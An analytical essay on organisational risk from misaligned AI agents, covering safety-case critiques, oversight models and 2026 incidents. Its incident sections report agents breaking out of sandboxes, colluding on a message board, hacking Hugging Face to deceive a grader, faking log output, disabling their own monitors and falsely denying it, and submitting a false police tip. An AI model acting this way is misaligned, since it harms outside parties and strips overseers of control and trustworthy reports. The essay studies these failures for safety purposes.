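Barrett and colleagues worked out how a model inside Google could cause severe harm. They found several pathways in which the model would need less stealth and awareness than DeepMind had assumed. A precursor pathway that weakens the safeguards may come before the one that causes the harm.

A misaligned model could weaken safeguards through small changes in its ordinary work on the company's code, cloud infrastructure or robotics research. It would probably need some awareness of its situation to choose its targets. The reviewers think it would generally not need stealth, because AI produces more changes than people can examine closely. If staff instead gradually come to rely too heavily on a well-behaved model, it needs only the ability to work autonomously, which developers are trying to give it anyway.

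Once safeguards are weak, a misaligned model might act on its own initiative, for instance by disabling the safety mechanisms of other AI systems, or an employee might mistakenly put a model in a position to do harm. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer gives a coding agent access to live systems, and the agent changes some of their settings. The change passes the automatic checks, and a second person approves it without realising that it makes an outage more likely. An ordinary variation in demand then sets off a failure that spreads through Google's cloud service to hospitals, airlines and payment companies. The agent has to be able to write code, but it doesn't have to be stealthy or aware of its situation.

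Either precursor can come before either kind of harm, which gives four combinations.

| How the safeguards weaken | A misaligned model acts on its own | An employee's mistake lets a model do harm |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model undermines them | One model loosens a check, and a more capable successor takes advantage | One model loosens the check that would have caught the employee's mistake |
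| Staff rely too heavily on a well-behaved model | Staff stop checking, and a later, misaligned model meets little resistance | Staff stop checking, and a faulty change goes through, possibly with no misaligned model involved |

Drift followed by misaligned action is the clearest hybrid pathway, because the institution fails first, for reasons unrelated to the agent. Drift followed by an employee's mistake may not include a misaligned agent, in which case it is an industrial accident involving AI. Deliberate undermining requires a failure by the institution as well as the agent, because the small changes get through only if reviewers trust AI-written work too much to check it carefully.

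The reviewers rated how plausible each pathway was but did not rate combinations of pathways. They rated drift as more plausible than deliberate undermining, though they thought deliberate undermining was becoming more plausible because models already write and review safety-critical code. They found their scenarios of employee error moderately plausible unless the company added further layers of defence. Their ratings for direct action by a misaligned model ranged from low, for helping somebody produce a biological weapon, to medium–high, for disabling safeguards.

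The ratings are the reviewers' judgements, and the reviewers did not assign probabilities to words such as "moderate". Their highest rating, for drift, applies only where oversight is weak, and they could not see how DeepMind supervised its models. The ratings are more useful as a ranking than as estimates of absolute risk. If ordinary over-reliance is more likely than sabotage, a misaligned agent may well benefit from gaps in oversight that no agent created.

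Researchers have begun to measure one part of this, the tendency of models to misbehave. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in around 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when an automated auditor actively tried to provoke failures (red-teaming). It also reports notably more scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5, which fits the reviewers' view that the risk of deliberate undermining is rising. However, the models sometimes recognised that they were in a test, and a rate of misbehaviour in simulations does not show how much damage the same model could do at a particular company.

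### Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

To challenge DeepMind's first premise, Barrett and colleagues looked for past cases of severe harm that had not required exceptional stealth. One was the trading firm Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million in 2012. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, found that Knight's system traded more than 397 million shares in 154 companies while processing 212 small orders from retail customers. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it did not own.

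According to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*, the first of two technical missteps dated from 2005, when Knight moved a section of code in its order-routing system. The disaster came seven years later, with a botched software update. Knight had a chance to prevent it, because the SEC found that an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails identifying an error before the market opened that morning. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

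On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike caused a much larger failure by sending its customers a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Barrett and colleagues put the losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more. The news report they cite gives only an upper estimate, "up to £2.3bn", but the worldwide total very probably exceeded $1 billion. The reviewers also conclude that a company can test a product thoroughly and still cause a disaster with the next update, and AI developers update their models continually.

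CrowdStrike is the better counter-example, because Knight lost less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers had set as their threshold. Still, Knight's unwanted positions totalled about $6.65 billion, so a loss of around 15% on them would have reached the threshold.

### Accidents and deliberate harm

Nobody at Knight or CrowdStrike intended to do damage, so these cases are limited evidence about misaligned agents. They do show that a single change can pass through a company's ordinary controls and do enormous damage, whatever the intent behind it. Reviewers who miss an honest mistake would probably also miss the same change if an agent made it on purpose, since the agent would only have to hide its reason for making it.

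But it is harder to cause a disaster deliberately than by accident. Large companies change their software constantly, and very few of the changes end in disaster. Knight's engineers did not need to know which update would nearly bankrupt the firm, but an agent that wanted this outcome would have to find a change that was both destructive and likely to pass review, which would require understanding the system in detail. The two accidents are therefore good evidence that an agent could do severe harm without exceptional stealth, but weak evidence that it could do so with little ability overall. The institution also affects how easily an agent can get the knowledge it needs, since agents that write and maintain most of a company's software learn much of it on the job.

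Accidents are also easier to stop than deliberate damage. Knight halted its orders after 45 minutes, with nothing working against its engineers. An agent that wanted the damage to continue would have to keep people from repairing it, so stealth might matter a great deal. Weak controls could let a fairly ordinary agent cause a billion-dollar incident even if it were nowhere near capable of permanently escaping human control.

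Barrett and colleagues mention a third case, which did involve deliberate deception. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, built up huge unauthorised positions and concealed them. The reviewers deny that this took top human-level stealth. DeepMind could answer that its premise makes an exception for the most skilled people and that Kerviel was one of them. But if everyone who gets past oversight counts as exceptionally skilled, no case could disprove the premise.

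### DeepMind's best reply

DeepMind can reply that its safety case was never about accidents such as a botched update. Most of the text concerns severe harm through scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In a separate April 2025 paper, DeepMind also described severe harm as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and excluded any harm that happens regularly. A loss that falls mainly on one trading firm would not qualify, and even the CrowdStrike outage might not.

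The safety case may also have been research rather than the basis for a decision to use the model. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory and the relevant capability levels as illustrative only. Barrett and colleagues could not establish which purpose DeepMind intended, and they applied the standards for a real decision. Some of their criticisms, such as the lack of a formal hazard log, matter less if the safety case was only research.

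This reply deals with the counter-examples, but the safety case would then cover much less. DeepMind's main claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", with no mention of scheming. Barrett and colleagues thought this breadth was intentional, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If DeepMind narrowed the claim, the safety case would no longer cover an employee's mistake or a dangerous change that a model proposed openly and a reviewer approved.

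Even the narrower claim would depend on oversight. DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples" as evidence that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper, only a short comparison with employees. DeepMind had not shown the premise to be true, though the reviewers knew too little about its controls to prove it false in DeepMind's case. Without that premise, the test scores cannot establish that the model was safe.

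### Testing the institution as well as the model

If the capability an agent needs to cause harm depends on the institution around it, developers have to provide evidence about both the agent and the institution. According to Barrett and colleagues, product tests are never enough on their own in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, where companies must also show that they control changes properly, that their safety staff are competent and that somebody has the authority to stop a release. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to do the same, and to state in advance what would invalidate a safety case, such as a new version of the model or a change in how the company uses it.

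A decline in oversight should be on that list. Suppose a safety case assumes that reviewers catch 90% of harmful changes. The company could test this every month by planting flaws, and stop relying on the safety case if the rate fell below 80%. Without such a check, the assumption could become false while the model's test scores stayed the same. The September escape at OpenAI showed that an assumption can be written down and still be false.

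Barrett and colleagues also want somebody independent to verify the testing system, because a model may help maintain the tests used to evaluate its successor. The model still needs to be tested, because a sufficiently capable agent might get past even rested, expert reviewers. A strong institution raises the level of ability an agent needs to get past it, but nobody knows by how much.

On 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind updated its 2025 announcement of the *Frontier Safety Framework* to introduce a new category of "tracked capability levels". The revised framework includes one for stealth and situational awareness. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, assesses the overall risk of loss of control, not just single capabilities, and lists the key assumptions behind that assessment. DeepMind also found that AI is automating some parts of its research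 and development but that people remain involved. Their involvement is reassuring only if they would notice a harmful change and could stop it.

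## When two failures multiply

A company that checks its AI agents less carefully gives a misaligned agent more opportunity to cause harm, and a more misaligned agent will use more of that opportunity. If the two failures multiply rather than add, modest declines in both oversight and alignment can greatly increase the risk.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, use a short formula for the amount of misaligned work that escapes verification:

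X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L

Tau (τ) stands for how well aligned the agents are, from 0 to 1. The share of their work that people can verify is s, and L is the total amount of work the agents do. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 software changes a month, and that a τ of 0.95 means 5% of the changes depart from what people intended.

| Alignment (τ) | Verified share (s) | Misaligned changes that nobody verifies (X) |
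|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 50 |

Worse alignment alone adds 5 changes to the original 5, and weaker verification alone adds 20, which would bring the total to 30. The actual total is 50, because another 20 of the additional misaligned changes would have been caught if verification had not also weakened. That 20 is the product of the two declines and the amount of work, 0.05 × 0.4 × 1,000.

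The amount of work matters too, because reviewers' time is limited. If the company's staff can verify 900 changes a month and its agents start making 2,000, s falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and X rises from 5 to 55, although the agents are no less aligned and the reviewers work as hard as before. Catalini and colleagues therefore suggest setting a limit on X and letting that limit determine how much work agents may do. With a limit of 5, the company in the last row of the table would have to cut its agents' work from 1,000 changes to 100.

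Multiplication also makes repair easier. X falls to zero if either alignment or verification is perfect, and improving either one reduces the harm caused by failures in the other. The company could cut X from 50 to 10 by restoring only its verification, or to 25 by restoring only its agents' alignment. These reductions of 40 and 25 add up to 65, which is more than the original 50, so they can't be treated as each failure's share of the blame.

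### Where the formula breaks down

The formula is correct only if misaligned changes are equally common in the verified and unverified parts of the work. In the first row of the table, the agents make 50 misaligned changes and a tenth of all changes go unverified, so about 5 of the 50 should be unverified. But agents that could tell which changes nobody would check might put all 50 among them. X would then be 50 even though the company had not weakened its verification, which is as high as the formula gives after both failures. Weakening verification would not raise X any further, because all 50 misaligned changes would already be unverified. The formula can also overestimate X. If staff can recognise the riskiest changes and verify all of them, X could be close to zero even though they skip a tenth of the work.

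Catalini and colleagues also treat verified work as safe, but the experiments on reviewers give little reason to do so. If reviewers catch only 60% of misaligned changes, they miss 18 of the 45 in the verified work. Together with the 5 that nobody examined, 23 get through instead of 5. At such a company, better reviewing would help more than reviewing a larger share of the changes.

Finally, X measures an amount of work, which may not be proportional to harm. One change that switches off a security scanner matters more than fifty clumsy but harmless changes.

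### How expertise and alignment change over time

So far τ and s have been fixed numbers. Catalini and colleagues add an equation for how human expertise changes and another for how alignment changes. In simplified notation, the first is:

Rate of change of E = W + P − δE

E is the stock of expertise, W is the share of time people spend on work that agents can also do, P is deliberate practice, such as training on a simulator, and δ is the rate at which expertise fades. If W and P stay constant, E settles at (W + P)/δ. For example, if people spend 0.4 of their time on such work and none on practice, and a tenth of their expertise fades each year, E settles at 4. If agents then take over three quarters of the work, W falls to 0.1 and E falls gradually towards 1. Half of that decline takes about seven years, so reviewers would still be fairly good for some time after agents took over the work.

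Expertise (E) affects s through the cost of checking. Catalini and colleagues assume that this cost rises with the reviewer's wage and with the time an error takes to become apparent, and falls as expertise grows. A check that cost $80 when E was 4 would cost $320 when E was 1, and if the company was willing to spend at most $200 per check, it would stop checking that kind of work.

This step depends on wages staying fixed. In an extension of the model, Catalini and colleagues let experts' wages rise faster than their efficiency, so a more expert reviewer costs more per check. Deskilling would then make checks cheaper, though presumably worse.

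The equation for alignment is:

Rate of change of τ = H(1 − τ) − ηGτ

H is the time people spend steering and checking agents. G is the verification gap, the range of tasks agents can do cheaply minus the range people can afford to verify, or zero if people can verify more than agents can do. η (eta) is how sensitive alignment is to this gap. The first term raises alignment and the second lowers it, so alignment (τ) settles at H/(H + ηG). With H at 0.19 and ηG at 0.01, it settles at 0.95. If the gap doubles, it settles at about 0.90, the same decline as in the table. If people stop steering and checking agents while a gap remains, alignment decays towards zero.

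Automation therefore makes both factors of the product worse. As agents take over work, people practise less and lose expertise, which makes checking harder. The verified share then shrinks and the gap widens, which lowers alignment. People could practise more to keep up their expertise, but their time is limited, so some of that practice may take time away from steering.

The "codifier's curse", as Catalini and colleagues call it, creates a feedback loop. When experts correct an agent's work, they produce records that developers can use as training data. Agents trained on these records can do more of the work through which people used to become experts, so there are fewer experts to correct them. Catalini and colleagues leave this loop out of their core equations to keep them manageable.

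In the model, misaligned agents do not directly damage oversight. In the fuller version, misaligned output uses up capital that would otherwise pay for more computing power, which if anything would slow automation. The model therefore omits deliberate sabotage and the mutual reinforcement that Mitchell and colleagues describe, in which an agent learns to write plans that make its reviewers less careful. Adding either would speed up the decline.

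Catalini and colleagues did not estimate the parameters from data. Nobody has measured η, and it is unclear what unit τ would have in a real company. The equations show the direction of change under the stated assumptions, but not its size or speed.

Even the qualitative conclusions depend on the form of the equations. In the simple equation for E, lost expertise always returns once people resume practice, and keeping a fifth of the original practice preserves only a fifth of the expertise in the long run. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) assumes that people need existing skill to learn more. In its model, skill does not recover once it falls below certain thresholds, but reserving 20% of tasks for work without AI preserves most of it. The evidence on deskilling is too thin to show which model is closer to the truth, which a company would want to know before deciding how much practice to fund.

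### A better checker with a weaker backup

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use a different model to examine what happens when an automated checker stops working and people have to replace it. In their illustration, an organisation with a highly informative checker detects 99.3% of errors in normal operation. Human skill adds so little to this that the organisation gives its staff no routine practice, and when the checker first fails, they detect 21.5% of errors. An organisation with a less informative checker detects 86.8% in normal operation, but it keeps its staff in practice, and they detect 75.0% when the checker fails.

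The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill and accept it as the cheaper option, so the loss doesn't require complacency. They may well be right when errors are random. If the checker is out of action 5% of the time and detection stays at its initial low level throughout each outage, the organisation with the better checker would still catch about 95% of all errors, and the other about 86%.

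A misaligned agent that waited for an outage would face a 21.5% chance of detection at the first organisation and 75.0% at the second, and the excellent average would not matter. Gan and Gan raise the possibility of errors timed to interruptions when they discuss AI safety. Their percentages are illustrative, like the parameters in Catalini's model, but an organisation could measure its own by switching off the checker for a test and counting how many planted errors its staff find.

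Retraining after the checker fails comes too late to catch the first errors. If people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training needs four periods to take effect, Gan and Gan calculate that an organisation must start with about 37% more skill than it needs. Accepting more false alarms is a faster emergency measure. In their example, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases detection at the start of the outage from 21.5% to 50.6% without extra skill.

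### Safeguards that fail together

Companies usually rely on several safeguards, hoping one will catch what another misses. If three independent safeguards each miss 10% of harmful changes, only 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three. This calculation fails when one cause disables several safeguards at once, which engineers call common-cause failure. In the fictional company that let AI write and check its software, a misleading summary could have deceived both the AI reviewer and the human reviewer, and an agent that maintained the automatic tests could have weakened those too.

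The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes a simple way to calculate the effect in its handbook for risk analysts. The beta factor model splits each safeguard's failures into an independent part and a part that strikes the whole group together. Suppose a fifth of each safeguard's misses have a shared cause. Each then misses 2% of harmful changes along with the other two, and 8% independently. The chance that all three miss is about:

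0.02 + 0.08³ ≈ 0.0205

That is 2.05%, roughly 20 times the figure for independent safeguards. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would lower it only to about 2.00%, and adding more could never bring it below 2%. Halving the shared part would lower it to about 1.07%, so the company would gain far more by making its existing safeguards less alike.

The beta factor model is crude because it allows only for failures of one safeguard or of the whole group, and ignores cases in which a shared cause disables two out of three. The share of one fifth is only an example. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report data from US nuclear plants, where the equivalent share for one type of failure in paired pumps is about 1%. Even a 1% share would nearly double the chance that all three safeguards miss, from 0.1% to about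 0.2%.

The nuclear data also show that common-cause failures can become rarer. Ma and colleagues count 32.8 such events a year from 1997 to 2001 and 3.3 a year from 2017 to 2020. AI developers have no comparable record, so they cannot yet estimate what share of their own failures have a common cause.

Many shared causes are organisational. The NRC's handbook lists design, environment, operating conditions and maintenance as factors that can link the failures of separate components, and the causes in Ma and colleagues' data include poor maintenance and inadequate procedures. To meet a single deadline, staff at an AI company could shorten the human review, postpone repairs to the monitor and skip a safety test. All three safeguards might then fail in the same week, even if they had nothing technical in common.

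### Alignment techniques with shared weaknesses

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the methods developers use to align their models. If ten techniques each failed 10% of the time, and their failures were independent, all ten would fail at once only one time in ten billion. If their failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail at once 10% of the time, and nine of them would add no protection.

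To judge which case is closer to reality, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. For example, a model might learn early in training to pretend to be aligned, or judging a piece of work might be about as hard as doing it. They found that the techniques sharing the most such conditions were three that fit easily into current training: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor. All five conditions that could defeat learning from human feedback could also defeat the other two.

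The alignment techniques with the fewest shared weaknesses would put companies that use them at a competitive disadvantage. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and doubt that private companies would accept this while their competitors did not. If so, the commercial pressure that loosens a company's safeguards also pushes it towards alignment methods that are likely to fail together.

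Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument instead of experiments. Two techniques can share a weakness and still fail on different occasions. The classification is also inconsistent in places. Dung and Mai list iterated amplification in their table as free of the risks of deception and collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. The comparison leaves out monitoring, safety tests and regulation, which may fail for other reasons. It supports the claim that combining the three cheapest methods adds less safety than it seems to, but it cannot provide a number for the beta factor model.

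### When AI checks AI

AI reviewers could relieve the shortage of human reviewers, but Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker built like the agent it checks will share its blind spots. They represent this by multiplying η by a penalty, which they assume is much greater than 1. AI checking then helps alignment only if it shrinks the verification gap by a factor larger than the penalty. With a penalty of 5, it would have to close 80% of the gap just to keep alignment from getting worse. Meanwhile, the company's records would show a rising share of verified work.

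Nobody has measured this penalty, but researchers have measured how often AI models make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time. However, they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. Hossain and colleagues convert such a correlation, ρ (rho), into an effective number of independent judges:

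Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the three leading models, the formula gives the equivalent of about 1.4 independent judgements. Ten judgements from smaller open models, with an average correlation of 0.21, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The formula measures how much independent information the group provides and does not predict how often a majority vote will be right.

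Using a checker from a different company helped little in this test. The errors of leading models from different providers were about as correlated as those of three models from Google. The errors of leading models and weaker open models had a correlation of only 0.07, but adding the weaker models as judges lowered accuracy. A mixed group of eleven was right 91.5% of the time by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

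The problem may grow as models improve. Both *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They also make fewer mistakes, so the number that none of them catches can still fall.

Other results suggest that AI checking is quite useful. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a more capable model rather than from using two different ones. A cheap model from another company did no better than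 the original model.

A model can catch most of the faults in its own work when told what to look for. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers gave models 89 pieces of their own code that a mathematical tool had proved to be insecure, and the models recognised 70 of them as vulnerable. The test included no secure code, so a model that flagged every sample would have scored perfectly. The result is still some evidence that a checker can catch errors made by another copy of the same model.

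All these tests used ordinary mistakes, and none included an agent trying to get flawed work approved or a checker inclined to approve it. If the two models shared a misaligned goal, the checker might detect a flaw and not report it, and its score on ordinary mistakes would not measure how likely that is.

### Many attempts at a small chance

Safeguards that stop almost every attempt can still fail against an agent that keeps trying. If an agent makes n independent attempts and each has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is:

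1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 0.1% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 99% after 5,000. A company that tested the agent 100 times would have a 90% chance of seeing no successes, and could easily conclude that its defences held. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a more general version of the formula, in which the chance varies from one request to the next. They point out that developers test models on hundreds or thousands of requests and then release them to answer billions.

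Such risks are partly predictable. Jones and colleagues measured how likely a model was to misbehave on each test request, including those where it had behaved well, and used the riskiest requests to project the risk across a larger number. When they forecast the riskiest of 90,000 requests from a sample of 900, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that later requests resemble the test requests, which may not hold for an agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

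The 63% figure also holds only if the attempts are independent. If the 0.1% is the chance that a company left one particular port open, an agent that tries that port 1,000 times still has a 0.1% chance, because all the attempts succeed or fail together. If the agent learns from each failure, or tries a different route each time, its chance may rise faster than the formula implies.

The other requirement is that nobody notices the failures. Suppose staff have a 1% chance of catching each failed attempt, and they shut the agent down when they catch one. The agent's chance of ever succeeding drops from 63% to about 9%. If they catch 10% of failed attempts, it drops to about 1%. A monitor that misses nine failed attempts in ten can provide strong protection against a persistent agent, as long as somebody acts on the first alarm. If staff became so overloaded that they caught 1% instead of 10%,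 the agent would be about nine times as likely to succeed.

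## What the incidents of 2026 show

On 27 June 2026 OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm about a test of its AI agents' hacking ability. Staff investigated and advised that the test could continue. Two weeks later, agents taking the same kind of test broke into another AI company, Hugging Face.

This is the best-documented case so far in which misbehaving agents and a failing institution were part of the same chain of events. Several smaller incidents that came to light in the same year differ in what the agents did, which safeguard was weak, how long people took to respond and how much harm followed.

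### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, and the company had turned off some of its products' safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full ability. The agents could still fetch software from a store on OpenAI's network that many other tests and training runs also used. They found flaws in the store, left messages for one another in it and eventually got through it to the internet. There they collected login credentials that people had accidentally exposed. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, using these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems.

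The trouble had begun in May, during training, when one agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files it could not open. It tried to break out of its sandbox to get them, but failed. Four days later another agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file, and by the next day other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. People at OpenAI saw parts of what followed at least four times.

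| Date (2026) | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules | The activity continued |
| 27 June | Agents using the store as a message board and as a route through the network | On-call staff advised that the test could go on |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the store, which had stopped working under their traffic | Staff took the store offline, closed the flaw and resumed testing on 7 July |
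| 19 July | Unusual activity linked to the store | Staff stopped the tests and contacted Hugging Face the next day |

The agents were back on the internet within a day or so of the restart. One team had seen the message board in May and others had seen it in June, but OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise its significance in early July. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* mentions the incident only briefly, as a sign of how dangerous the models have become, but how staff handled the alarms is better evidence for its argument about organisations. Even so, staff missed the signals for six weeks rather than drifting over years, and the advice on 27 June may have been an ordinary misjudgement by whoever was on call.

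OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A critical review, *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, objects that the company wrote "could" instead of "should". The objection is fair at least for 27 June, when the responders already knew that the agents were communicating and had found a way through the network. The only downside of a pause for OpenAI would have been some delay to a test.

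The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to part of its computing infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to the company's private code, but the change never took effect. Inside OpenAI, they replaced a trusted file with one they controlled, which other test runs could have loaded. OpenAI found no evidence that any did, and it found no effect on its customers' data.

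Hugging Face detected the attack, ended it and announced it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, which did not yet suspect its agents, contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. OpenAI told the public the following day.

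### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, and an independent analysis came out the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two members of METR's staff and Redwood Research's chief scientist wrote the analysis. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the July tests used the message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

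The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Each had to break into a program using one specified flaw, but for many programs this was impossible. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to produce the correct answers without breaking in. They did not submit those answers, because they had read a paper about the test and concluded that a grader would examine the record of their work and disqualify them. So they looked for ways to deceive the grader, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the grader worked.

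OpenAI was not using a grader of that kind. The agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had, so the attack was pointless even as cheating. The attack also casts some doubt on the idea that stricter checking discourages dishonest work, because these agents expected strict checking and responded by trying to defeat the checker.

The agents knew they were going beyond the task. Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they act, and Wijk and colleagues could read it. One agent noted that attacking an outside company was out of scope, then continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed some restraint. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulative. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack joined in.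 In roughly 1,300 records, the investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

Sharing a message board also made the agents more dangerous than the same number working alone. They passed on what they learned from their failures, so their attempts were not independent. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own test because the results could help the others. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a long time.

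The three investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the period the investigation covered and could remove confidential information, although the investigators say they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They caught the model making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them, since copies of it had taken part in the attack. The investigation also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its response or the origins of the behaviour in training. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's own account of its conduct, although there is independent evidence of what the agents did.

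The two reports are hard to reconcile on whether agents altered logs. The investigators found at least 96 records in which agents had faked part of the output, always as small and obvious tests. OpenAI states that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The companies' monitors may use different logs from those the investigators read. Even so, anyone relying on such records after an incident would need to know which ones an agent can alter.

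Of the public cases, OpenAI's account of the training comes closest to showing how weak oversight can make misalignment grow. The company reviewed the research model's training and found that cheating had become more common. One agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program gained access to the original, copied it and was rewarded for it. Agents also began to share information through unauthorised channels, and the more serious cases rose sharply during one training run. Some of this training happened while the May and June message board was running. OpenAI thinks the training reinforced the habit and made the July message board more likely. This fits the evidence, but OpenAI did not train a comparison model without the message board, so it cannot tell how much difference the board made.

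### Two public bodies that learned late

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

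The delay was a separate failure from the breach. The officials responsible for the portal did not know about the breach for at least two months, so they could not check what the agent had reached or look for the weakness it had used. If the agent had taken medical records or left a way back in, the delay would have mattered a great deal. Hugging Face limited the damage in July because it noticed the intrusion itself, but a public agency with fewer security staff might not notice one.

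Anthropic's agents caused a stranger incident in July. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older model from Anthropic's smallest current range, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it did little harm. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, 2026).

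On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described a wider set of cases in which Claude had acted on real websites during tests and internal work. In most of them, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension suggests that access controls were the weak safeguard. Anthropic had let models it was still testing use the websites of people who had not agreed to take part, and its monitoring was too slow to make up for this.

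The Philadelphia case also shows how little ability an agent may need to cause harm. Submitting a form on a public website takes no hacking skill, and a small, older model managed it. The tip did no damage because it ended up in spam. A more plausible tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person, even if the agent were no better at evading oversight.

### Agents that switched off their monitors

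In two incidents in October, OpenAI's agents disabled safeguards. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes both, based on a report that OpenAI updated on 20 October. In the first, on 3 October, an agent making a repair disabled automatic alerts to the security team. Somebody had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the second, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program to a new system removed the program's connection to a monitor so that the program would match a reference version. The agent then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

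Both agents had considered whether to preserve the monitoring before they weakened it. OpenAI suggests the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, in which a model pushes too hard to complete its task, but acknowledges it has no "satisfying explanation". Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that the agents were doing internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not consider these its most severe incidents.

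The institutional weakness was that agents doing routine work had permission to change the systems that monitored them. Reserving such changes for a person would be easy, and OpenAI is working to make monitoring harder to disable. The cases closely resemble the precursor pathway that Barrett and colleagues described in April, in which a model weakens a safeguard during ordinary coding. But nothing suggests that either agent was trying to enable later harm, and no larger incident is known to have followed. OpenAI found the second change by 6 October and made both cases public two weeks later.

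The false denial is the more worrying part, because an engineer who relied on that agent's summary would have believed the monitor was still in place. Many overloaded reviewers approve changes after reading only a summary, and they could make the same mistake.

### Noticing a problem and stopping it

In the incident that OpenAI's monitor flagged within 15 minutes, a person opened the alert three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Even with an instant alert, the agent would have kept running for more than two and a half hours.

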